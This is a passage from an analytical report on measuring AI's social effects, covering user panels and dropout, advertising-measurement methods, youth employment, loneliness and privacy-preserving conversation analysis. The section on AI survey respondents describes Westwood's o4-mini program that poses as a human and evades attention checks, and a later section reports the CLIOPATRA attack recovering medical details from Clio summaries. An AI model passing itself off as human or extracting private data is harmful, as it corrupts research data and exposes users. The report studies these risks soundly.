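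The answer depended on the questionnaire. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on how connected they later felt. Researchers whose tracker used only one of these measures could conclude either that chatbots cause loneliness or that loneliness leads people to use them, depending on which measure they chose.

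Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and interviewed 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers kept them in the analysis and recorded their use as zero, to avoid counting only people who stayed. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to continue.

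Zhang and colleagues found that users who were more engaged at the start tended to remain so, and that greater engagement at follow-up was associated with lower well-being. Through this indirect link, one standard deviation more engagement at the start predicted well-being only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. They found no significant direct link between engagement at the start and later well-being.

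The data fit the idea that chatbots displace human company, because people who used chatbots more at follow-up spent less time with other people. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. Losing a job or a partner could have changed all three, and it is unclear from the data which changed first. A third survey would help establish the order.

Character.AI's models or moderation may also have changed between the surveys, but Zhang and colleagues could not check because they had no access to the company's record of updates. The researchers in the steering trials controlled the models, but they were not testing a commercial product. Researchers running a user panel could at least ask people at each wave which model and settings they were using.

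Some panels record behaviour without asking questions. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used browsing data from the research company Comscore to track when households started using ChatGPT. Households with incomes above $200,000 were substantially more likely to have used it. The data cover only websites visited on home computers, so they miss phone apps and use at work. One of the measures, whether a household has ever used ChatGPT, does not change when a household stops using it, so a tracker would need a second measure to detect people giving it up.

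### Who drops out

PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* gives the retention figures for Folk and Dunn's panel. The table lists them alongside figures from three other studies.

| Study | Length | People at the start | People who completed it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | 183 | 155 | 85% |
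| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,539 | 981 | 39% |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | 2,149 (answered at least one wave) | 979 (answered all four) | 46% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 months | 1,182 | 439 | 37% |

Dropout reduces precision even when the people who leave are typical. If only 37% of the 500 users in the first example return, the standard error of the change rises from 1.7 points to 2.8. If 30% return, it rises to 3.1 points, the same as with two fresh samples of 500, although the panel then needs only 150 second interviews instead of 500.

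Bias is harder to correct. Fang and colleagues excluded people who missed three daily tasks in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages a session or answered surveys late. People who disliked the chatbot were probably more likely to be excluded, so the results describe those willing to talk to it every day for a month. If some versions of the chatbot put off more people than others, the nine groups may also no longer be comparable.

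In the companion chatbot trial, about 12 people left the chatbot group and 16 left the word-game group. The similar numbers are reassuring, but the two groups could still have lost different kinds of people.

Zhang and colleagues could not contact most of the participants they lost. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment company, which pays people to take part in online research. Of the roughly 478 who were still active, 92% returned. Recruiting people directly and keeping their contact details might have prevented much of the loss.

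The odds of returning for the second wave were 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intensive chatbot use at the start, and 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher well-being. The panel therefore lost more of the heavy users, a possible concern for safety monitoring, but kept more of the people who had been unhappy at the start. Nobody knows how many people became worse off after the first wave and then left. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 in the first wave to 4.41 in the second, but some of that fall could come from happier people leaving, unless both averages cover the same 439 people.

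Researchers usually correct for dropout by weighting. Suppose a panel starts with 200 heavy users, of whom 30% later suffer some harm, and 800 light users, of whom 10% do. The true rate is 14%. If 40% of the heavy users and 70% of the light users return, the unweighted rate among them is 12.5%. Counting each heavy user 2.5 times and each light user 1.43 times restores the original mix and gives 14%.

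Weighting works only if the heavy users who return resemble those who leave. Suppose harmed heavy users are especially likely to leave, perhaps because they have stopped using the product and do not want to discuss it, so only 15% of the returning heavy users report harm. The weighted estimate is then 11%, and researchers cannot detect the error from the data.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which also tries to account for unmeasured differences. It estimates each person's chance of returning and uses that estimate to adjust the analysis of later outcomes. The correction is convincing only if it includes a variable that affects whether people return but has no separate effect on the outcome. The strongest predictor of return was the number of tasks a person had previously completed successfully on Prolific. That is a reasonable choice, but people who complete many online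 tasks may also spend less time with others, which would weaken the correction.

Bounding makes fewer assumptions than weighting. If 80% of a panel returns and 30% of those report harm, the rate for the whole panel must lie between 24%, if none of the missing people suffered harm, and 44%, if all did. If only 37% return and the same share of them report harm, the range is 11% to 74%, which is almost useless. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used both weighting and bounding, and AI's lasting advantage over human persuaders held under each.

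### AI programs that answer surveys

Some panel members may not be people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes online surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model. It receives an invented age, income, education and home state, keeps its earlier answers in memory, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time.

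Its answers were also consistent with one another. When given an older persona, it reported having adult children and spending no time at children's sporting events. It named 75% of state capitals correctly, which is suspiciously good, but only 30% when its persona had little education. Researchers often check that panel members give the same birth year or family size in each wave. A program that stored its persona between waves would pass this check more easily than a forgetful person.

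Such programs would also distort a panel's measurements of change. If one member in ten is a program that always repeats its first answer, a true change of 10 points among the human members appears as 9. The repeated answers also raise the correlation between waves, so the calculated margin of error shrinks even though the estimate is less accurate. The risk is even greater in a study of chatbots' effects, because the program Westwood tested could guess a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that supported it.

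In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that it is much easier for a program to complete one survey than to stay in a panel undetected. Companies such as Prolific keep a lasting identity for each respondent, check devices, compare behaviour over time and look for unusual patterns across many accounts. A program would have to build a credible history and get past all of these checks. Rothschild and colleagues also criticise Westwood for withholding the program's code, which prevents others from repeating the test. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction between completing a survey and staying in a panel is sound, and Westwood did not test a program inside a managed panel.

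Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a field test led by Andrew Gordon, the Prolific employee who co-wrote that reply. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies appeared to contain machine-written text. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, about 16% of 400 responses did. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from older scripted bots, because the chatbots that Gordon's team tested outperformed people on nearly every measure.

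Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys that AI had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had. With samples of that size, the true error rates could plausibly be as high as about 2.4%, and a program designed to evade the detector might succeed much more often. Prolific funded the study and has not released the detector to outside researchers, as Westwood pointed out. The test is good evidence that AI programs had not yet flooded the better panels, but Gordon would not confidently predict even the next few months.

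People also cheat. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker identities for sale and groups that exchange advice on getting into paid surveys. If a panel member sold their account, the buyer would look like the same person with new opinions. The panel would then overstate how much opinions had changed, whereas a program that repeats its answers hides change.

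Westwood calls for new ways to validate data and less reliance on online samples that anyone can easily join. For a panel of AI users, researchers could recruit from a list of postal addresses, confirm each member's identity at every wave and interview a random subset by video. These steps cost more per respondent, but a panel needs fewer respondents because it is more precise.

### What would a panel of models be?

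People on a consumer panel age between surveys but remain the same people. A dated version of an AI model keeps the same weights until its provider withdraws it, so researchers who question dated versions eventually lose every member of their panel.

They could instead follow a product, such as the default model in ChatGPT, and study whichever version is in use at the time. This resembles returning to the same addresses and interviewing whoever lives there now. Cen and colleagues did this unintentionally with GPT-4o.

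In a panel of products, researchers need to separate changes within versions from changes due to replacement. Suppose ten chatbots each give unsafe answers to 20% of test questions in January. By July, six have the same version and the same rate, while the other four have new versions with a rate of 10%. The average has fallen to 16%, entirely because of the replacements. Existing users of the four updated chatbots now get safer answers, whereas in the earlier example the arrival of light users lowered the average without helping anyone who was already dependent.

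The precision formula also applies to models, with test questions in place of people, as in Miller's question-by-question comparisons. But asking one model 500 questions gives a precise result only for that model. For conclusions about chatbots in general, precision also depends on the number of independent models, and there may be only a dozen.

The closest equivalent to a person may be a user account on a chatbot that remembers past conversations. The account persists when the provider replaces the model, and its stored history can change later answers. Researchers could maintain a set of test accounts for years, each with its own history, and ask the same questions through all of them. The answers from two accounts on the same model might then diverge. A tracker that starts every conversation from a blank account would never detect this.

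## Correlating exposure with outcomes

A panel shows which people changed but not why. To find out whether their advertising was responsible, advertisers usually compare how much of it they ran with changes in awareness and sales over the same weeks. Researchers now make similar comparisons between how much people use AI and changes in their jobs or wellbeing.

### Awareness gained per unit of advertising

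Oral-B topped YouGov's *UK Advertisers of the Month* (2026) for October. The share of British consumers who had seen an advertisement for the brand in the past two weeks rose from 18.4% in September to 26.9%. A little of the rise is probably due to chance, because YouGov lists only the brands that rose most. The commercial may have been unusually memorable, or Oral-B may have spent a lot on advertising.

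Millward Brown's Awareness Index separates these explanations by dividing the gain in advertising awareness by the weight of advertising behind it. Advertisers measure weight in rating points, and 100 rating points equal an average of one viewing per person in the target audience. An index of 5 means 100 rating points add about 5 percentage points to awareness. If Oral-B's rise of 8.5 percentage points required 170 rating points, its index would be 5. If it required 850, the index would be 1, and the company might want a better commercial.

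This simple division ignores the advertising of earlier weeks, which people have not entirely forgotten. Simon Broadbent, a British advertising researcher, dealt with this in 1979 by treating advertising as a stock that builds up and decays. He called it adstock:

A(t) = x(t) + kA(t − 1)

Here x(t) is the advertising in week t, and k is the share of the previous week's adstock that carries over. With k at 0.8, a short campaign looks like this:

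| Week | Rating points bought | Carried over | Adstock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| 3 | 0 | 144 | 144 |
| 4 | 0 | 115 | 115 |
| 5 | 0 | 92 | 92 |
| 6 | 50 | 74 | 124 |

Suppose awareness would be 10% without advertising, and each 100 points of adstock adds 5 percentage points. Awareness is then 19% in week 2 and still 14.6% in week 5, when the brand is not advertising.

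At this rate, adstock halves about every three weeks. Practitioners typically report half-lives of two to five weeks, while some academic estimates range from seven to twelve weeks. For the same effect in the first week, a half-life of ten weeks implies about three times the total effect of a half-life of three weeks.

The index measures whether people remember advertising, not whether the advertising increases sales. In *Ad effectiveness and Ad awareness*, Feldwick, Cook and Carter noted how eagerly advertisers and agencies had adopted it as a single measure of effectiveness, and asked what it meant. Case studies in the conference paper *Measuring awareness* link faster growth in awareness to faster growth in the number of people buying the brand. But a brand that gained buyers for another reason, such as being stocked in more shops, would also become better known.

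### From advertising to sales

A marketing-mix model tries to allow for those other reasons. It is a regression that divides sales among several causes:

sales = base + β × adstock + γ × price + δ × season + error

The analyst's software chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors, and β is the estimated number of extra sales per unit of adstock. Analysts can also use a tracker's measures as the outcome instead of sales. *Building a Portfolio of Brand Equity Metrics That Are Sensitive to Advertising* (Eriksen, 2012), a master's thesis, did this for Royal Beer, a Danish brand, with adstock for the brand and its four largest competitors. All nine measures responded to television advertising to some extent. For the five most sensitive, including unaided awareness and perceived value, the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, which corresponds to 7% to 26% of the variation.

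Eriksen left out the weather, the season and the economy. Danes probably drink more beer in summer, and brewers plan their campaigns with this in mind, so some of the correlation may come from the time of year. According to *Case Studies in Advertising*, β is right only if advertising is uncorrelated with everything in the error term. Firms routinely break this condition by advertising in their best markets, in their peak seasons and for their most promising launches.

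Suppose a toymaker sells 10,000 toys in an ordinary month with £100,000 of advertising, and 30,000 in December with £300,000. A regression without a term for the season would estimate that advertising sells 100 toys per £1,000, even if Christmas accounted for the whole increase. A defence of modelling in The Next Web (2021) recommends analysing about three years of data, which would include three Christmases. This helps only if the December budget varied for reasons unrelated to how good a Christmas the company expected. If the toymaker spends £300,000 every December, more years of data would not separate the effect of the extra advertising from the effect of Christmas.

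Online advertising makes the problem worse because platforms choose who sees each advertisement. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary jewellery campaign. Of the people who did not see the advertisements, 0.02% bought the jewellery, compared with 0.9% of those who saw them without clicking. But the platform's software had learned that women were more likely to buy and had aimed the campaign at them, so almost all of the people who did not see the advertisements were men, who were unlikely to buy anyway. A firm could therefore see a 45-fold difference in purchase rates even if the advertisements had no effect.

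### Checking the correlations against experiments

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, 2015) tested how large this error can be at eBay. When eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its own name, 99.5% of the visits they had brought came through the free search results instead. For other search terms, the researchers switched off eBay's Google advertisements for 60 days in about 30% of American regions, chosen at random. Regressions estimated the return on this spending at more than 4,100%, or more than 1,600% after adjusting for region and date. The experiment's estimate was −63%, with a 95% interval from −124% to −3%, so eBay was probably losing most of the money. The advertisements influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the spending went on regular customers who would have bought anyway.

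eBay might have been an unusual case, since almost everyone already knew the site. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough*, took 663 experiments that were representative of the large ones American advertisers ran on Facebook. The typical experiment covered 7.3 million people for 30 days. Facebook randomly assigned some of them to a control group and, whenever the campaign's advertisement would have appeared, showed them the runner-up in the auction for that space. The control group therefore saw what it would have seen if the campaign had never existed.

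The researchers then pretended that there had been no control group. Within the group eligible for the campaign, they compared people who had seen the advertisements with people who had not, and adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, including age, interests and past purchases. They used two methods. One matched people who had similar chances of seeing the advertisement, and the other, called double machine learning, used flexible models to predict both who would see it and who would buy. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the advertising raised each outcome:

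| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method overstated the median effect on purchases almost fivefold. The errors vary from campaign to campaign, so an advertiser cannot correct them by dividing every estimate by five. In a related set of 15 Facebook experiments, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023) found that in half the studies every method missed the true increase in purchases by a factor of three. The 2016 version found that models sometimes came close, but that it was hard to predict when.

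Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Who sees an advertisement depends on an auction held each time a space becomes available, and Facebook did not keep the details of every auction. Few advertisers have close to 5,000 facts about each customer, so their own models are unlikely to do better.

### Why experiments can also fail

Random assignment removes the bias, but variation in how much people spend can still hide the effect of advertising. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 experiments by American retailers and financial firms with a combined advertising budget of $2.8 million. In the typical retail campaign, the advertising cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return at a 50% profit margin, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person over about two weeks. But sales averaged $7 per person with a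 standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot.

With a million people in each group, the standard error of the difference in sales is $75 × √(2 / 1,000,000), or about 11 cents. An experiment of that size would usually detect a 35-cent effect. The company also wants to know whether it made money, and it would break even at 28 cents. Distinguishing 35 cents from 28 with 80% probability requires a standard error of 2.5 cents, and therefore about 18 million people in each group. According to a World Bank blog post on the study, only 10 of the 25 experiments were large enough to detect any effect, and only 3 were large enough to distinguish a return of zero from one of 50%.

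Such small effects also make correlations unreliable, because the bias from targeting can easily be larger. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, an advertisement costs half a cent to show and a sale earns $30, so it breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. They calculate that modest targeting, which makes the people who see the advertisement 10% likelier to buy even without seeing it, would create a difference 600 times as large as the break-even effect. But the figure of 600 assumes an increase of 10 percentage points, which is not modest. If targeting raised the chance of buying from 5% to 5.5%, the difference would still be 30 times the break-even effect.

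Many advertisers cannot run experiments. A national television campaign reaches every region, leaving none for comparison, and a small firm has too few customers. Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) list other reasons companies avoid experiments, including the technical limits of advertising platforms and the cost of not advertising to part of the audience. Some effects, such as those on brand image, also take too long to measure this way, since few companies would stop advertising in a tenth of the country for two years.

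In these cases a model is better than comparing sales before and after a campaign, because it at least allows for known changes in price and season. Its estimates are most credible when the company also runs occasional regional experiments to check the model. They are least useful for a well-known brand whose measures barely move. Riquier jokes in *Advertising tracking is broken* that when such a measure does change, the client usually calls the research agency to ask who made a mistake.

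### What counts as exposure to AI

Nobody buys AI use in rating points, so researchers have to choose another measure of exposure. Each measure tends to be higher for particular kinds of people or firms:

| Measure | What it records | Who or what scores higher for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | How long a person spends with a chatbot | People with more free time, more work to do or fewer people to talk to |
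| Share of workers or firms using AI | Adoption | Large firms and growing firms |
| Exposure of an occupation | How many of its tasks AI could do, or how often people use AI for them | Office jobs, graduate jobs and jobs that people can do from home |
| Share of traffic on a new version | How far an update has spread | Paying customers and people who update their apps quickly |

Firm size alone can create a misleading correlation between AI use and outcomes. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees, conducted between February and April 2026. After adjustment for industry, 64% of firms with 20 to 49 employees used generative AI, compared with 83% of those with 1,000 or more. Large firms also differ in pay, training and staff turnover. The survey distinguished experimental, limited and intensive use, which a yes-or-no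 question would have combined.

Firms that expect to grow may also adopt AI sooner, much as advertisers spend more when they expect to sell more. Banque de France (2026) found that euro-area manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. AI may have helped them grow, or growing firms may have had more money to spend on it. In the second case, comparing them with other firms would make AI look good for employment and could hide any jobs it had replaced.

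The effects of AI use, like those of advertising in the adstock model, may persist after exposure stops. A worker who used AI for ten hours a week in spring may still rely on it, or have lost some skill, after a summer without it. Researchers could apply Broadbent's formula to hours of use instead of rating points, but k would be harder to estimate. Advertisers can estimate it from bursts of advertising with gaps between them, while many people use AI every week, leaving few gaps in which to measure how fast its effects fade.

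### Jobs for young workers

Studies of employment mostly measure exposure by occupation. Researchers score each occupation by how much AI could affect it, or how much people already use AI for its tasks, and then compare the scores with employment records (Brookings, *Research on AI and the labor market*). The best-known example is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August. It tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Its main exposure scores are based on estimates of which tasks a language model could do. A second set is based on how often people use Claude for each task, and whether they use it to replace their own work or to assist with it.

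Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. There was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

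The researchers have changed which estimate of the gap they emphasise. Their earlier versions emphasised estimates of 13% and then 16%, which adjusted for what was happening at each firm. They now emphasise the simple gap, which has widened by 4 points, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Comparing the first headline figure with the latest would wrongly suggest that it had widened by 6.

Young workers can widen the 19% gap just by changing occupations, so it doesn't measure the share of them who lost jobs. Suppose there are 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations and 1,000 in others, and 50 move from the first group to the second. The groups then number 950 and 1,050, a gap of almost 10%, although everyone still has a job. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data fell by only about 2%, so moves like these, or new entrants choosing different careers, could explain a good part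 of the gap.

Exposed jobs also differ from other jobs in ways unrelated to AI. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that remote work makes employers less willing to hire young people. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that jobs that can be done from home are also the easiest to automate, and reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs in France. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they controlled for remote work, rising interest rates and technology firms. But statistical controls are less able to separate remote work from AI exposure when the two coincide closely.

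Education is a harder problem, because the gap shrinks when the researchers control for how educated an occupation's workers are. Graduates may have had a difficult few years for other reasons. AI may also compete most with the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect. In their summary, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) add that some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive, not causal.

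French data are partly consistent with this. In October 2026, *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

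These findings are compatible. If 20 of a firm's 100 workers leave each year and the firm replaces them all, it hires 20 people. If only 12 leave the next year, it hires 12. Hiring has fallen by 40% and no jobs have been lost, but graduates looking for a first job have fewer openings. Comparing firms could still miss a real loss of jobs if growing firms adopt AI first.

A Statistics Canada study in November found that young people may be having more trouble getting jobs, but not necessarily because of AI, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics' report on the same study adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a generally weak market for young workers.

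The American study's main finding concerns employment, while those of the French and Canadian studies concern hiring. Together, the three studies make it likely that something is reducing opportunities for young people in exposed American and French occupations, but they do not establish how much of the reduction is due to AI. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (June 2026) concluded that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms' adoption was still modest.

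### Loneliness and AI companions

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain for loneliness. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

Such a difference can arise even if AI has no effect. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of them try an AI companion, compared with a quarter of the other 700. That makes 325 users, close to Gallup's share. Of these users, 150 (46%) are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. In a survey, users would be about twice as likely to be lonely, although the companions had not made anyone lonelier. The same figures could appear if companions did cause loneliness, or if something else, such as moving to a new city, led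 to both loneliness and companion use.

Gallup also found that about 93% of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if everyone without one had used an AI companion, about four-fifths of companion users would still have such a friendship. But people with friends can still be lonely. Because Gallup interviewed each person once, its data cannot show whether loneliness or companion use came first. Even in Folk and Dunn's four-wave panel, the results depended on how loneliness was measured.

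### Randomising a rollout

AI providers can answer some of these questions much better than outside researchers, because they decide who receives each version. A provider can give an update to a random half of accounts, or to almost everyone while keeping a random 5% on the old version as a holdout. This is the same design as Facebook's control group and eBay's regional test.

Providers often release updates in stages, but a staged release is an experiment only if the provider picks the first users at random. OpenAI gave GPT-6 to paying users a day before others, so comparing the two groups on that day would mostly have shown how paying users differ from free ones. If OpenAI had given it first to a random half of each group, the comparison would have been fair, though brief.

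A longer holdout would have helped Anthropic investigate the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code. If the company had kept a random tenth of users on the previous default for reasoning effort, it could have compared complaints and completed tasks between the two groups. The three faults overlapped, so Anthropic would have needed a separate random holdout for each change to tell their effects apart.

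Large providers have enough users to avoid much of the imprecision that Lewis and Rao describe. Suppose 1% of accounts show some sign of dependence. With a million accounts in each group, the smallest rise the provider would usually detect is from 1% to about 1.04%. For a harm that affects one account in 10,000, the rate would have to rise by about 40% for the same experiment to detect it. Detecting rarer harms would take larger groups or more time.

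When a feature reaches only the people who choose to turn it on, the provider should compare everyone who was offered it with everyone who was not. Comparing users of the feature with everyone else would bring back the selection problem. Suppose one in ten people offered the feature turn it on, and signs of dependence appear in 5.2% of those offered it and 5.0% of those not offered it. If the offer alone has no effect, the whole difference of 0.2 percentage points comes from the people who turned the feature on, so their rate must have risen by 2 percentage points. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues make the same adjustment for people who are eligible for an advertising campaign but never see it.

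The groups also have to stay separate. Facebook could recognise the same person on every device because its users have to log in. Someone in an AI provider's holdout may receive the new version through a second account at work or by using the product without logging in. This makes the two groups more alike and usually makes the update's effect look smaller than it is.

### What a holdout misses

An update can affect people who do not receive it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and a random half get an AI system that writes better applications. Of the 500 people with the system, 60 (12%) get a job, compared with 40 (8%) of the 500 without it. The experiment shows a benefit of 4 percentage points. But if everyone had the system, there would still be only 100 jobs, so the average benefit would be zero. Advertising has the same problem when a campaign takes customers from a competitor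 without enlarging the market.

Effects that spread between users can also make a harmful update look harmless. If a new version produces more false claims and its users share them, people in the holdout will read and believe some of them too. False beliefs then rise in both groups, so comparing the groups understates the damage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give such wider effects as one reason comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't may not show how AI affects employment. Another is that a firm may stop hiring now because it expects to adopt AI next year.

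Providers can reduce the problem by randomising whole companies, schools or regions instead of individuals, so that most of the people who affect one another receive the same version. This makes the estimates less precise, because people in the same company resemble each other. With 200 companies of 500 workers each and a correlation of only 0.02 within companies, the formula for NewsGuard's clustered answers shows that the 100,000 workers provide about as much information as 9,100 independent ones. Randomising regions also doesn't contain effects that cross regional borders, such as the spread of false claims online.

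A holdout on the old version measures the difference between two versions, not the effect of using AI at all. If both versions make people equally dependent, the experiment will find no difference in dependence. To measure the effect of using AI, researchers need a group without the product, as in the trial that gave some participants word games instead of a companion chatbot. A provider cannot easily create such a group, because people who lose access to one chatbot can use another. It also cannot randomly assign young people to occupations, so the answer to the question about jobs will still depend partly on correlations.

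Slow effects are also hard to measure. A skill may take years to decline, but providers withdraw old versions and seldom want to maintain them for a small group. If the new version fixes a safety fault, keeping some users on the old one would expose them to a known danger. A provider could still randomise the order in which users receive the fix over a few days. This would show the fix's immediate effects but not those that take months to appear.

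## Records of actual use, and who gets to see them

A holdout is useful only if researchers can measure what happened to each group. Most of the studies described so far did this by asking people, but people forget which commercials they saw last month, and few could say how many hours they spent with a chatbot in the spring. Advertisers therefore began to record what people watched and bought. AI providers have a much larger record in their users' conversations, but each provider holds only its own record and decides who may study it.

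### From diaries to meters

Television researchers once relied on diaries in which panel members wrote down what they had watched. A people meter replaces the diary by registering the channel, and each person in the household presses a button to show that they are watching. Scanner panels similarly record shopping, with members either scanning the barcodes of their purchases at home or showing a card at the checkout that links the purchases to their household.

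Single-source data join the two records for the same household or person. Colin McDonald of the British Market Research Bureau made an early version in 1966 from paper diaries of viewing and buying. Suppose a household buys coffee every two weeks and has seen a brand's commercials before some of these purchases but not others. Researchers can compare the two kinds of purchase within that household, so lasting differences between households, such as income, cancel out. Differences between weeks can still distort the comparison, because a family that is at home more in one week may both watch more television and drink more coffee. The research company IRI avoided this problem in some American towns by combining single-source data with a holdout. It sent different commercials to different households over cable and compared their recorded purchases.

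Recording largely solved the problem of faulty memory, though panel members sometimes forget to press the button, and a meter counts someone who has fallen asleep in front of the television as a viewer. Advertisers still needed surveys to learn about motives, because a purchase record shows that someone switched brands but not whether they liked the commercial, wanted a change or found their usual coffee sold out.

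Single-source data were also expensive. In January 2006 the research companies Nielsen and Arbitron completed a pilot panel, Project Apollo, with more than 11,000 people in 5,000 American households. Members carried a pager-sized meter that picked up broadcasts, and they scanned their purchases. Seven large advertisers, including Procter & Gamble and Walmart, joined the steering committee. The project closed in February 2008 because of its cost, its small sample and too little commitment from clients.

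### Analysing conversations without reading them

A chatbot provider does not need to hand out meters, but it has too many conversations for staff to read, and many are private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how Anthropic has language models read the conversations and shows its analysts only summaries of large groups:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. A request for help with a letter to a named landlord might become "write a letter about late rent".
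2. The system converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, as Cen and colleagues did, and groups similar answers into clusters. It discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations.
3. A second model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that could identify a person or a small group.
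5. The system arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which are probably messier. Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49, less than MarginLab's 50 programming tasks would cost at API prices.

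Small errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations, requests for advice on whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, and requests that broke the company's election rules in about 0.002%. Even if all 250,000 conversations were American, the last two figures would represent only 25 and 5 conversations. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would produce 25 false cases. Even with a perfect classifier, the weekly count of 25 would have to rise to about 46, and the count of 5 to about 15, before a comparison of two such weeks would usually reveal the change.

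Clusters are also poor for tracking trends. If the system sorts each month's conversations afresh, it may split or merge last month's categories, in which case their shares can't be compared across months. Clusters are better for discovering uses that nobody expected. To measure a trend, analysts need to ask the same questions about every sample, as a survey tracker does. *SHIP* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems for open exploration, such as Clio, from those that collect particular facts about each conversation. It proposes a method that preserves the links between facts, such as which medical tests doctors suggest for which symptoms.

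### How strong is the privacy protection?

To protect privacy, Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, relies on models following instructions and on discarding small clusters. Anthropic says it gives employees no access to raw conversations. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system, not the live one, and found that an outsider could recover medical details from up to 65% of the invented chats they targeted. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described protections it was exploring. A later outside audit that Anthropic commissioned identified no users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors did not consider attackers with inside knowledge of a research project. Kairouz works at Google Research, and Google has a competing method.

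That method, *Urania* (2025), uses differential privacy, which gives a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for every possible result,

probability with a given conversation included ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that conversation from the result. Before publishing a count, analysts add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. With ε at 1, the noise barely changes a count of 10,000 but would make a count of 5 unreliable. Google researchers have since used Urania to study requests to Nano Banana, the company's image generator. According to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), their analysis would have been impossible if it had required looking at the images directly.

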